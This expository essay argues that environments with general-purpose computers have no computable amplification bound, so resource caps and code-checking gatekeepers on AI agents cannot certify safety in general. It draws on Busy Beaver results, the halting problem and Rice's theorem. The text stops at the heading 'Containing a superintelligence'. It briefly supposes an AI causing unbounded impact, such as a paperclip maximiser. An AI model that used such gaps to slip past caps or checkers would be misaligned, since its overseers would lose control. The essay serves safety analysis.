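# Why environments that contain general-purpose computers have no finite amplification bound

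## Resource caps, amplification and general-purpose computers

A resource cap is a fixed limit on how much money, energy, computing time or other resources an agent (any person or program that acts in pursuit of goals) may use. Caps are attractive in AI safety because they work even when nobody knows what the agent wants. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that an agent with any goal at all needs resources, above all computing power, so whoever controls the resources has leverage over what the agent can do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) builds budgets into its concept of an agent, which is something that pursues a goal while deciding how much computation, money, risk and human attention to spend on it.

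Resource caps address an older worry that an AI may, as *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) puts it, have an unboundedly large impact while pursuing a simple objective. An AI that values making paperclips, for example, has no obvious reason to stop after the first few. A cap would stop it from outside when its budget ran out.

Whether it would really stop the damage depends on the agent's surroundings. A budget of one match is a tight cap in a swimming pool and a very loose one in an oil depot. So the cap, call it R, needs a second number beside it, which says how far the environment can multiply what the agent puts in. If no input ever has an effect more than G times its own size, then an agent that may spend at most R is subject to a guarantee:

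effects ≤ G × R

If a program may send 100 messages in a network where each message sets off at most 50 others, directly or indirectly, the program can cause at most 5,000 further messages. If G does not exist, the right-hand side of the formula is undefined, and the cap alone does not provide the guarantee.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda, proposed looking for a related kind of limit, upper bounds on what AI systems and people can do with given computing resources. One use would be to estimate whether a group of hackers had enough computing power to re-program a powerful AI system. Unlike G, which describes the environment, these bounds describe the agent. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) was more pessimistic, arguing that because nobody can fully know the consequences of actions, no clear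 line separates capability limits that guarantee good outcomes from those that leave gaps. The argument about computers is more specific, because it attributes the lack of a finite bound to one feature of the environment, the presence of machines that run any program they receive.

### Effect, gain and the choice of unit

An *effect* is the size of the change that an input causes in the environment, measured in a unit that the analyst fixes in advance, such as messages sent, machines switched on or joules released. The *gain*, or amplification, of an input is its effect divided by its size. A *gain bound* is a number G such that E(x) ≤ G × |x| for every input x, where E(x) is the effect of x and |x| is its size. A series of inputs counts as one long input here, because two harmless messages may together do something that neither does alone.

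Saying what an AI causes requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) compares the world in which an AI is running with the world in which the signal to turn it on never arrived. The two worlds differ in the position of practically every particle, so a useful measure has to pick out some variables and ignore the rest. The paper suggests using millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.

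Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. The voter picks Alice over Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins by that one vote. The effect of the breakfast is one if measured in ballots, but it could run to billions if measured in public money that Alice spends and Bob would not have spent. Armstrong and Levinstein would still call this low impact, because anything could have swung so close an election. A gain bound, however, has to cover every input, including those whose effects nobody could have foreseen.

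A bad choice of unit can hide the problem. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "empowerment", a measure of how many different futures an agent can choose between. An agent that can set any one of N equally likely, distinguishable states has an empowerment of log₂ N bits. Ten binary digits of input have 1,024 possible values, so they can select among at most 1,024 outcomes, which is ten bits of control from ten bits of input. Measured this way, the gain never exceeds 1 in any environment. The bound is the same whether the outcomes are 1,024 patterns of coloured lamps or 1,024 different wars, so it doesn't limit the harm an input can cause. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) rejects empowerment as an index of human loss for much the same reason, because it has no connection to what people can still attain by their own standards. Claims about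 gain bounds therefore mean little without a stated unit, and the interesting units count things in the world.

### Triggers and supplies

A very large gain doesn't violate the conservation of energy, because the output can draw its energy from a separate source. A relay, for example, is a switch with an electromagnet. A small current through a coil pulls two contacts together, which closes a second, separate circuit. The coil of Omron's *G5LE power relay*, a cheap component, uses about 400 milliwatts. Its contacts can switch 10 amperes at 120 volts, enough to run a 1,200-watt heater, so the gain is 3,000. With direct current, the contacts are rated for 8 amperes at 30 volts, or 240 watts, and the gain falls to 600.

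All of the heater's 1,200 watts come from the power station, and none from the coil. The power station is the *supply*, meaning the stock of energy, machines or money that an input releases but does not itself provide. Ross Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes all amplifiers this way. A crane driver's effort goes entirely into moving switchgear, and none of it goes into lifting the load. Energy is strictly conserved in each of these two stages. Ashby remarked that there is no real amplification for the crane's designer, but there is for the man who has to load ships, and that both are right. Resource caps call for the second view, because the driver's budget covers the work of his arm but not the coal that powers the crane.

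The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873) that the work that sets stored energy free may be infinitesimally small, and in general "bears no definite proportion" to the energy released. His examples include a spark that kindles a great forest and a rock, loosed by frost, balanced on a mountainside. This comes close to denying that a gain bound exists, although Maxwell was writing about free will, not resource caps. The effect is still limited in all his examples. When the forest has burned down, the effect has reached *saturation*, the point at which it stops growing because the supply has run out.

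### What makes a computer general-purpose

Anyone can look up the gain of a relay, because a relay does only one thing. The same is true of a lever, whose gain in force is the ratio of its two arms. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* has a worked example in which someone uses 1,000 bits of selection to make a thermostat, which then corrects the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year. At one bit per correction, that is 36,500 bits, an amplification of about 36. (The figure can exceed 1 in bits because the information about each day's temperature comes from the water, not the designer.) But the thermostat will only ever regulate temperature, so its owner can work out the amplification in advance.

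A *general-purpose* computer, also called universal, is a machine that can run any program given to it as data. The idea goes back to *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936). Turing imagined simple machines that move along a paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. He showed how to write any such table as a string of letters and turn the letters into digits, so that every machine has a number. For example, one machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever has a 47-digit number beginning 313325. Another machine can take such a number as its input. Turing described a machine that can compute exactly what any other machine computes, given that machine's description on its tape.

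*Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) explains how a universal machine imitates another machine. One region of its tape holds a description of the other machine, which serves as its program, and a second region holds a running record of that machine's state. The universal machine reads the latest entry in the record, finds the rule in the description that applies, writes the next entry, and repeats. It treats both the program and the record as strings of letters to compare, copy and erase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Turing Machines* connect this treatment of programs as data to John von Neumann's computer architecture and today's stored-program computers.

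A lever's gain depends on how the lever is built, but a general-purpose computer's gain depends on the program it runs. The program is part of the input, so whoever sends the input also chooses how the computer responds to it. To have any outside effect beyond giving off heat, the computer needs an *actuator*, meaning any device or service through which a program changes something outside its own computation, such as a relay, a mail server or a bank's payment system.

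De Mol stresses that Turing's model assumes a machine has unlimited memory and time. Some functions that are computable in the model would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. One of the main disputes is how much of the argument holds on real hardware.

### The halting problem

If the program determines the effect, the natural precaution is to inspect it before running it. The best-known limit on inspection is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. It asks for a way to tell from a program's text whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

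No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Strachey (1965) gave a short proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Suppose a perfect checker, T, takes any program and returns True if that program eventually stops and False if it does not. Now write a program P that first applies T to P itself, then loops forever if T returns True and stops at once if T returns False. T is wrong about P whichever value it returns, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

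The step in which P examines itself is valid because programs are data, so a program can contain its own text or receive it as input. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) led a computer program through a version of the argument, suggesting definitions and intermediate lemmas while the program checked the steps.

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no procedure answers it correctly in every case. People can still tell that some programs will stop, such as one that adds two and two and then stops, and the proof doesn't prevent them from settling many harder cases. It only rules out a method that works for every program. Running a program doesn't always settle the question, because a program that is still going after a week might stop in the next second or never.

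Other questions can be proved undecidable by what De Mol calls reduction, which means showing that a procedure for answering the new question would also answer one already known to be undecidable. Any program can be modified by removing its actuators and adding a final instruction to switch on a lamp. The lamp then lights if and only if the original program stops. A procedure that could always determine whether the lamp would light would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists, even for an effect as small as lighting one lamp.

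### Three claims about bounds

The claim that an environment "has no bound" can mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse. An imaginary printer with endless paper helps distinguish them. The effect is the number of sheets it prints, and the size of an input is the number of keystrokes.

If the supply of paper is unlimited, it is easy to show that no finite amplification bound G exists. Suppose the printer accepts a number and prints that many sheets. Six keystrokes can produce 999,999 sheets, a gain of about 167,000. Twelve can produce almost a trillion, a gain of about 83 billion. For any G, a long enough number produces a larger gain. This printer contains only a counter, not a general-purpose computer, and nothing about it is undecidable. With a general-purpose computer, the gain can grow far faster, since some quantities grow faster than any program can calculate.

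**No general procedure can compute the bound, even when one exists.** Suppose each printer in a range has a single button and its own built-in program, which runs when someone presses the button. If the program stops after t steps, the printer prints t sheets. If the program never stops, the printer prints nothing. Each printer therefore has a finite gain bound, either t or zero. But no procedure can take the text of any such program and always return a valid bound. If a procedure could return a valid bound B for every program, we could solve the halting problem by running each program for B steps, because a program that hadn't stopped by then never would.

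**No general procedure can tell which environments have a bound.** In a third range, each printer accepts a number N and runs its built-in program for N steps. It prints N sheets if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise nothing. If the program never stops, the printer never prints, so any G is a valid bound. If the program stops, every larger N produces N sheets, so no G is a valid bound. Deciding which of these printers have a bound is therefore the halting problem again. Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly any question about what programs do.

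The difference matters in practice to anyone who sets a cap. If no G exists, no search will find one. A bound that exists but that nobody can compute may well keep people safe, though they cannot rely on it. If the only problem is that no procedure classifies all environments correctly, a designer can still choose a particular environment and prove a bound for it.

The first two claims can also both be true of the same environment. Suppose the cap is 1,000 keystrokes. Only finitely many inputs fit within it, so if each has a finite effect, the largest of those effects is a ceiling for that cap. But no fixed ratio between cap and ceiling holds for every cap. If the environment contains a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory, time and supply, there is also no general way to calculate the ceiling from the cap.

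No single paper appears to set out the whole argument. The account of triggers and supplies comes from physics and cybernetics, the impossibility proofs from the theory of computation, and the interest in caps from AI safety. The two positions are that no finite bound exists and that no procedure can certify one (establish it by a finite proof that others can check). The replies are that real machines are finite and noisy, that designers can restrict an environment until a bound is provable, that real cascades run out of supply, and that an agent may never find the inputs with the largest effects.

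## The argument that no finite bound exists

### The most that n bits can do

The argument assumes an environment that contains one universal machine with unlimited memory, time and power. The machine has a single actuator, which emits a pulse whenever a program triggers it. A pulse might stand for a message, a payment or a pump switching on. The input x is a program, its size |x| is its length in bits, and its effect E(x) is the number of pulses it causes.

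Let A(n) be the largest number of pulses that any halting program of at most n bits can cause. A halting program can cause only finitely many pulses, so A(n) is finite for every n. The argument is about how fast A(n) grows as n increases.

A(n) is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) notes that the idea makes sense in any reasonable programming language. *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Aaronson, 2020) gives a definition that counts the running time, in steps, of programs of at most n bits. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) instead uses the largest number such a program can output, and notes that counting running time gives the same function, up to a constant number of bits in n. Pulses can also be counted instead of steps, because a short fixed routine can run any other program and pulse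 once at each of its steps. This changes n by at most the length of that routine.

### Why A(n) overtakes every computable function

Suppose there is a limit f such that an input of n bits can never cause more than f(n) pulses. Suppose also that f is computable, meaning that some program can work out f(n) for every n. It can be any such function, including n², 2ⁿ, or a tower of n exponents. Assume that f never decreases. (If it does, replace f(n) with the largest value f has taken up to n, which is also computable and at least as large.) The following steps produce an input that exceeds the limit.

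1. Pick a number n, and write a program that contains n, the instructions for computing f, and a loop that sends pulses.
2. Have the program compute f(2n) + 1, pulse that many times, and halt.
3. Measure the program. The instructions take the same number of bits, c, whatever n is. The number n itself has about log₂ n binary digits. The program also has to show where the number ends, and a simple way is to write every digit twice and finish with the unequal pair 01. That brings the total to about c + 2 log₂ n bits, if c includes the few bits left over.
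4. Choose n large enough that c + 2 log₂ n is no more than n. This is always possible, since log₂ n grows far more slowly than n, and every larger n will do as well.
5. The program now has at most n bits, so A(n) is at least f(2n) + 1. That is more than f(2n), and therefore more than f(n).

Suppose f(n) = 2ⁿ and the instructions need 1,000 bits. For n = 1,020, the program has 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 bits, so it just fits. The limit allows 2¹⁰²⁰ pulses, but the program sends 2²⁰⁴⁰ + 1, a number with 615 digits. The same construction works for every n above 1,020. A more complicated limit takes more bits to describe, so c is larger and the limit holds for slightly longer inputs, but it still fails for inputs only slightly longer than its description.

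The proof would also work with f(n) + 1 in place of f(2n) + 1. Using 2n leaves a margin, so the limit fails even if every bit of input counts twice. The doubled digits don't matter much either. Andreev compares languages in which a program has to mark its own end with languages in which it does not, and finds a difference of little more than log₂ n bits.

A constant gain bound G corresponds to the limit f(n) = G × n, which is computable. So for every G there is a program x of at most n bits with E(x) > G × n, and therefore with a gain above G. The result also rules out a weaker and more useful kind of bound, a gain curve that rises with the size of the input. No computable formula gives a safe ceiling on the gain for every input size.

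Aaronson gives two proofs for running time. One, the argument about the one-button printers, shows that a computable limit would solve the halting problem. Every computable limit therefore fails, but this proof doesn't rule out that it fails only at scattered sizes. The other proof, like the one above, builds a program that computes f and then exceeds it. This gives the stronger result that the limit fails at every size beyond some point.

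Measuring A(n) on a logarithmic scale, such as decibels, does not give it a computable bound either. If log A(n) stayed below some computable f(n), then A(n) would stay below a computable exponential of f(n), which the proof rules out. Ord (2024), in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*, points out that taking the logarithm any fixed number of times still leaves a function that outgrows every computable one.

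A(n) itself is well defined and bounds the effect of every halting program, but no program can calculate it for every n. Ord similarly observes that if a physical computer could act as a universal machine, its longest finite run on inputs of size n would grow as fast as the Busy Beaver function, though nobody could measure that quantity directly. Anyone can time a single run, but finding the longest finite one also requires knowing which of the programs still running will never stop.

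### What fifty bits can do

Radó's original game uses small Turing machines. Each has two tape symbols, 0 and 1, and starts on a tape full of zeros. The number of states, n, measures the size of the machine, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder in 1989. Here is the whole machine:

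| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

Each of the ten entries takes one bit for the symbol, one for the direction and three for the next state or the command to halt, for a total of 50 bits. The machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. If the actuator pulses at every step, the gain is roughly 940,000 pulses per bit. If it pulses only once for each 1 on the tape at the end, the effect is 4,098 pulses and the gain is about 82.

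Aaronson, drawing on a survey by Pascal Michel, explains that the 47 million steps come from a machine that in effect repeats a small piece of arithmetic, though this is hard to see from the table. The machine starts with x = 0. If x is divisible by 3, the machine replaces it with (5x + 18)/3. If x leaves a remainder of 1, the machine replaces it with (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, the machine halts, so the length of the run depends on how many replacements happen before that remainder occurs. The sequence begins 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and ends at 12,284, which leaves a remainder of 2. Each replacement takes about 5x²/9 steps, so the last one, from 7,366 to 12,284, accounts for some 30 million steps.

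The records for smaller machines give no warning of this:

| States | Bits in the table | Longest halting run (steps) | Steps per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 107 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 50 | 47,176,870 | about 940,000 |

Some halting five-state machines exceed a gain bound of 100, which might have seemed very cautious to someone who had studied every machine with up to four states. A bound of one million covers all the halting five-state machines, but some halting six-state machines far exceed it.

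Proving that 47,176,870 is the maximum required showing that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts. Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof. Leaving out redundant tables reduced the 16,679,880,978,201 possible ones to 181,385,789 machines. Programs called deciders then settled nearly all of these. Most deciders look for a set of tape configurations that includes every one the machine will reach, that the machine's rules never lead out of, and that contains no halting configuration. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. No decider worked on the last thirteen machines, so they needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

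The proof is written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. A contributor known only as mxdys completed it in 2024, building on two years of work by an online collaboration called bbchallenge. Coq takes about ten hours to check the proof on an ordinary laptop, according to bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* (2024). The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing accepted the paper for its June 2026 meeting in Salt Lake City, according to bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026).

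A six-state table takes 60 bits. The best lower bound for its longest run, which mxdys found in June 2025, is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* notes that 10↑↑4 already has far more digits than the universe has atoms. The six-state bound is a tower of tens whose height is given by a second tower of tens. The height of the second tower is given by a third, which is about eight tens high. Dividing the bound by 60 to get the gain makes no visible difference to a number this large.

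The exact six-state value is unknown. On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge still listed 1,303 machines that nobody had proved either to halt or to run forever. Deciding whether one six-state machine, Antihydra, halts is a problem much like the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens when you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number x with 3x + 1.

For larger machines, the value of S can be impossible to prove from standard axioms. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(748) either, since anyone who knew the value could in principle settle the matter by running the machine for that many steps.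 Written out like the five-state table, the machine takes about 18,000 bits, or a little over two kilobytes.

### Latches and endless loops

Devices much simpler than a universal machine can have infinite gain. A latch is a switch that stays on after a single pulse, such as a relay whose own contacts keep feeding current to its coil. If a latch controls a heater, one pulse keeps the heater on until somebody cuts the power. If the energy supply and the time are unlimited, so is the effect in joules, and no finite G exists. In software, an endless loop that emits pulses takes only a few bits. Even the smallest Turing machines can run forever. Aaronson notes that a one-state machine on a blank tape either halts on its first step or moves in one direction forever.

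A latch is enough to show that no constant G exists, so the proof about A(n) is unnecessary if that is the only question. But latches and endless loops are easy to fix when they are the only problem. An engineer can add a timer that opens the latch after an hour, and a 1,200-watt heater then releases at most 4.32 million joules per touch.

One difference between a universal machine and a latch is how much the sender can choose. A latch has a single response, which its builder chose. The sender of a program can make the machine produce exactly 1,000,003 pulses, one pulse at each prime-numbered step, or any other pattern that a program can generate. If the pulses are commands to other equipment, the sender decides both what that equipment does and how much it does.

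The other difference is that no computable formula gives a safe limit for the universal machine, even if every program that never halts is excluded. (No program could do this screening, because of the halting problem, but suppose it is done anyway.) Every remaining input then has a finite effect, but A(n) is unchanged, because it never counted the endless loops, and it still outgrows every computable limit. The printer that accepts a number has no constant G either, but n keystrokes always produce fewer than 10ⁿ sheets, so its owner can calculate a safe ceiling for any cap on keystrokes.

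The argument depends on the sender being able to choose any halting program. In a programming language whose rules guarantee that every program halts, anyone can find the largest effect of n bits by running every n-bit program. A timer on the universal machine would also limit the effect, since a machine that runs for at most T steps can pulse at most T times.

A(n) also leaves out programs that pulse a finite number of times and then run forever without pulsing again. Their effects are finite, but the gatekeeper would reject them because they never halt. Without the gatekeeper, the maximum finite effect is even larger. In *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, Aaronson (2021) discusses machines that beep and may go silent without halting. The function that records their last beeps grows so fast that nobody could compute it even with a complete list of the ordinary Busy Beaver numbers.

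### How this differs from chaos

Chaotic systems also turn small causes into large effects, but their amplification is much milder because it has a limit that can be calculated for any given number of steps. In a smooth system where distances grow by at most a factor of L per step, two states that start a distance d apart are at most Lᵗ × d apart after t steps. If L is 2, for example, an error can grow by at most a factor of about a billion in 30 steps.

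Over a fixed number of steps, the pulsing computer's effect is easier to limit, because t steps allow at most t pulses. Its total effect is hard to limit because the program determines how many steps it runs, and no general method can calculate an upper limit on that number from the program's text or length.

In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) separated these two kinds of unpredictability. He began with a standard chaotic system, the horseshoe map, which stretches a region of the plane, folds it and lays it back over itself. Each relevant starting point corresponds to an endless string of digits, and each step of the motion shifts the string by one place. Predicting the system t steps ahead therefore takes about t digits of the starting state, and anyone who has them can just look up the right one. A better measurement allows a longer forecast, and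 long-term questions, such as which points return to where they started, are easy to answer.

Moore then changed the rule slightly. At each step, the system reads a few digits near the centre of the string, replaces them according to a fixed table, and shifts the string left or right by an amount that also depends on those digits. Such a system can imitate any Turing machine, with the string as the tape and the machine's state written into the digits near the centre. The machine halts exactly when the moving point enters a particular region of the plane. Whether a given point will ever enter that region is therefore undecidable, even when its coordinates are exact fractions and there is no measurement error to amplify.

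These systems often amplify small errors less than ordinary chaotic systems do. In one of Moore's examples, the distance between neighbouring points grew more slowly than exponentially because left and right shifts partly cancelled out. In simulations, the net shift appeared to grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Low sensitivity to small errors is therefore not evidence that a system's long-term behaviour is predictable.

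Such a system need not look like a computer. Moore showed how to build one from a single particle bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors, though he called his examples somewhat contrived. In his systems, even whether the motion is chaotic is undecidable. *Universality in Computable Dynamical Systems* (González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2025) reviews later work that embeds Turing machines in the steady flow of an idealised fluid without viscosity. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that physicists have since linked undecidable questions to a growing number of physical systems.

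## The argument that no procedure can certify a bound

The proof about A(n) works because the sender may submit any program. If a machine accepts any program and has unlimited time and supply, no gain bound exists, so there is nothing to certify. The owner could screen programs one by one, but no screener can be perfect because the halting problem is undecidable.

Most computers are less open. A payroll system runs the software its owner installed and accepts only data from outside, such as names, hours and bank details. Because senders cannot choose the program, they cannot use the construction that defeats every computable limit, so a gain bound may well exist. If the system makes one payment per employee record, its gain is one payment per record, however long the file is. The owner might reasonably want a proof of this before giving an agent access.

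Only some installed software has a gain bound, and because the problem is undecidable, no procedure can determine in every case whether a given piece of software has one. It also isn't always obvious which kind of system one has. Spreadsheets can contain formulas and web pages can contain scripts, so software that seems only to read data may be running programs that strangers wrote.

### Rice's theorem

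Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. It concerns the function a program computes, which is defined by what the program returns for each input and by which inputs make it run forever. A property of these functions is non-trivial if some programs' functions have it and others' do not. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can read any program's text and always tell whether the program's function has the property. Examples include whether a program returns zero for at least one input and whether it computes the same function as another given program.

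The usual proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose a procedure could decide some non-trivial property Q.

1. Consider a silent program, which runs forever on every input and never returns anything. Assume that it lacks Q. (If it has Q, work with the opposite property instead, since the same procedure decides both.)
2. Some program q has Q, because Q is non-trivial.
3. For any machine M, write a new program that first simulates M and then, if M halts, does whatever q would do with the input.
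4. If M halts, the new program computes the same function as q and has Q. If M never halts, the new program never returns anything, so it lacks Q.
5. The procedure's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether M halts, which no procedure can do for every M.

Writing the new program doesn't require knowing whether M halts. It only requires copying M's description into a template.

*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a shorter proof that uses self-reference. Suppose program a has the property and program b lacks it. A third program applies the supposed procedure to its own text, then behaves like b if the answer is yes and like a if the answer is no, so either answer is wrong. This construction requires programs to be able to run a or b, refer to their own text, and decide the property. Programs can do the first two, so no program can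 decide the property.

It is undecidable whether a program can interpret all other programs. So no procedure can always tell whether installed software that appears to accept only data is really a general-purpose computer that anyone can program by sending it a file.

### The reduction for gain

Rice's theorem as it stands doesn't apply to gain, because gain isn't quite a property of the function a program computes. A program that sends a million messages and then runs forever returns nothing, just like the silent program, but has a very different effect. A small change to the proof gives the result directly.

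For any machine M, we can build an environment whose fixed software answers each incoming message with one pulse. The first message also starts a background simulation of M, which has no connection to the actuators. If the simulation halts, the software permanently switches on every actuator.

If M never halts, each message causes exactly one pulse. A message is at least one bit long, so the gain never exceeds 1. If M halts, a single message has an unlimited effect and no G is valid. A procedure that could always tell whether such an environment has a gain bound would therefore solve the halting problem. So would a procedure that only checked one particular bound, such as G = 100.

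The question remains undecidable even if every response is finite, so putting a timer on actuators that would otherwise stay on forever does not solve the problem. One example is the printer from the introduction, which prints N sheets if its built-in program stops within N steps. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a similar program, which always returns an answer, to show that guaranteed termination does not help when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

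The hidden computation can be a search for a solution to a polynomial equation rather than a simulated computer program. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) starts from such equations. No procedure can tell, for every one of them, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, and equations of degree four are enough for the proof. An environment could try one set of whole numbers after another and switch on its actuators if it found a solution.

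Pérez-Acle gives an even simpler example. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture is unproved, so nobody can certify that this short, readable program will leave the safe closed.

Running time behaves much like gain. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) proved that no procedure can always determine whether a machine runs in constant time, that is, whether some fixed number of steps is enough for every input. The same is true of polynomial and exponential time. The constant-time question is close to asking whether any bound G exists, without specifying its value.

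Specifying a bound in advance sometimes makes it possible to check. *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn+D* (2013) shows that a procedure can check whether a one-tape machine always finishes within, for example, 100n + 1 steps on inputs of length n. If such a machine ever breaks the limit, it does so on some fairly short input, so checking the short inputs is enough. This works because one-tape machines that run this fast can, as Gajser showed, recognise only patterns that a device with a fixed, finite memory could also recognise. For machines with several tapes, no procedure can check even a linear time limit with known constants.

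### What watching can confirm

Even when a question is undecidable, it may be possible to confirm one of its two answers. If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it until it does. But no method can eventually confirm every case of a program that never halts. If one existed, we could run it alongside the program and wait for either to stop, which would decide the halting problem, and that problem is undecidable.

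Pérez-Acle applies this to a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, which programs an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper uses rulebooks, and every approval or rejection needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is that a program must never open the safe, the certificate of a violation is the number of steps after which the safe opens, and a machine can check it by running the program for that long. But a program that simulates M and then opens the safe complies exactly when M never halts, so a rulebook that certified every compliant program would confirm every case of non-halting.

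Pérez-Acle also proves a general version for rules about visible actions, including actions that a program takes before it returns an answer or without ever returning one. A rulebook can certify all the programs in a category only if a finite record of actions is always enough to show that a program belongs there, whatever it does later. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" can meet this condition, but "never opens the safe" cannot. If some programs satisfy a rule about visible behaviour and others break it, the silent program must fall into one of those two categories. No rulebook can certify every program in that category, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

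The silent program has a gain of zero, so it satisfies every gain bound. It follows that, for any given G, observation can confirm every violation, but no rulebook can certify every environment that stays within the bound. One input with a gain of 940,000 disproves a claimed bound of 100, but a year in which no input has a gain above 100 doesn't prove it. A limit on running time would make the question decidable, though Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right may need about as long as the program itself.

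If nobody specifies G, even the absence of a bound is impossible to confirm in general. An observed gain of a billion is consistent with a G of two billion. A modified printer shows that no cleverer method would help. It accepts N, runs its built-in program for N steps, and prints N sheets only if the program is still running. If the program never stops, the gain grows without limit as N increases. If the program stops after t steps, the printer prints nothing for any N above t, so a bound exists. A method that confirmed every missing bound would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. The original printer shows in the same way that no method can confirm every existing bound. Pérez-Acle finds a similar problem with the rule that every customer must eventually get an answer, since neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed in general.

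### A program that the checker misses

A checker is *sound* if it never approves a bad system. Soundness is easy to achieve, for example by approving only programs that contain no instruction to open the safe. But such a checker is incomplete, meaning it fails to approve some good systems.

For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a good program, q, that the rulebook misses. The program searches all possible certificates for one that proves, by the rulebook's standards, that q never opens the safe. If q finds such a certificate, it opens the safe.

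If the rulebook certified q, q would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified a bad program. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies q. This means that q's search never succeeds and the safe stays closed, so q is a compliant program that the rulebook omits. The construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result that lets a program obtain and use its own text.

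The program q consists of the rulebook's certificate checker and a fixed amount of extra code. If the checker is n bits long, q is about n bits long too. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers, and each time the extra code was between 938 and 949 characters long. So q, the program the checker misses, is not far larger than the programs the checker was meant to handle.

The same construction works for gain. The software in an environment can answer each message with one pulse while it searches for a certificate that its own gain is at most 100. If it finds a certificate, it switches everything on, which pushes the gain above 100. A sound rulebook therefore cannot certify this environment, so the search never succeeds and the gain never exceeds 1.

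People who trust the rulebook can follow this reasoning and see that q is harmless. They could add q to the rulebook as a special case, but the enlarged rulebook would miss a new program, built from the enlarged checker. Adding any finite list of missed programs fails in the same way, so a sound rulebook must omit infinitely many compliant programs. This doesn't show that the omitted programs are common, and Pérez-Acle presents the theorems as worst-case results.

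Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a different kind of limit, based on the complexity of what is being verified. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string, x. Hasan's theorem is that every sound proof system has a threshold for n above which it cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) is greater than n".

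Suppose the system could prove, for some very large n, that a specific string has no program shorter than n bits. A program could then list the system's proofs, stop at the first one that establishes this for some string x, and print x. That program has a fixed part plus about log n bits to specify n, so it is much shorter than n bits. But it prints x, which contradicts the proof that x has no program that short.

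Hasan's proof does not establish the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, because the proof uses only the second half of the statement, about K(x). If a policy requires every output to begin with a zero, a checker can certify a zero followed by a million random digits by reading only the first digit, though it cannot prove that the million digits have no short description. Similarly, a payroll system's gain bound may be very easy to prove even if its list of employees is enormous and irregular. Complexity alone doesn't prevent certification, so Hasan's theorem adds little to the case against certifying gain bounds.

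### Containing a superintelligence

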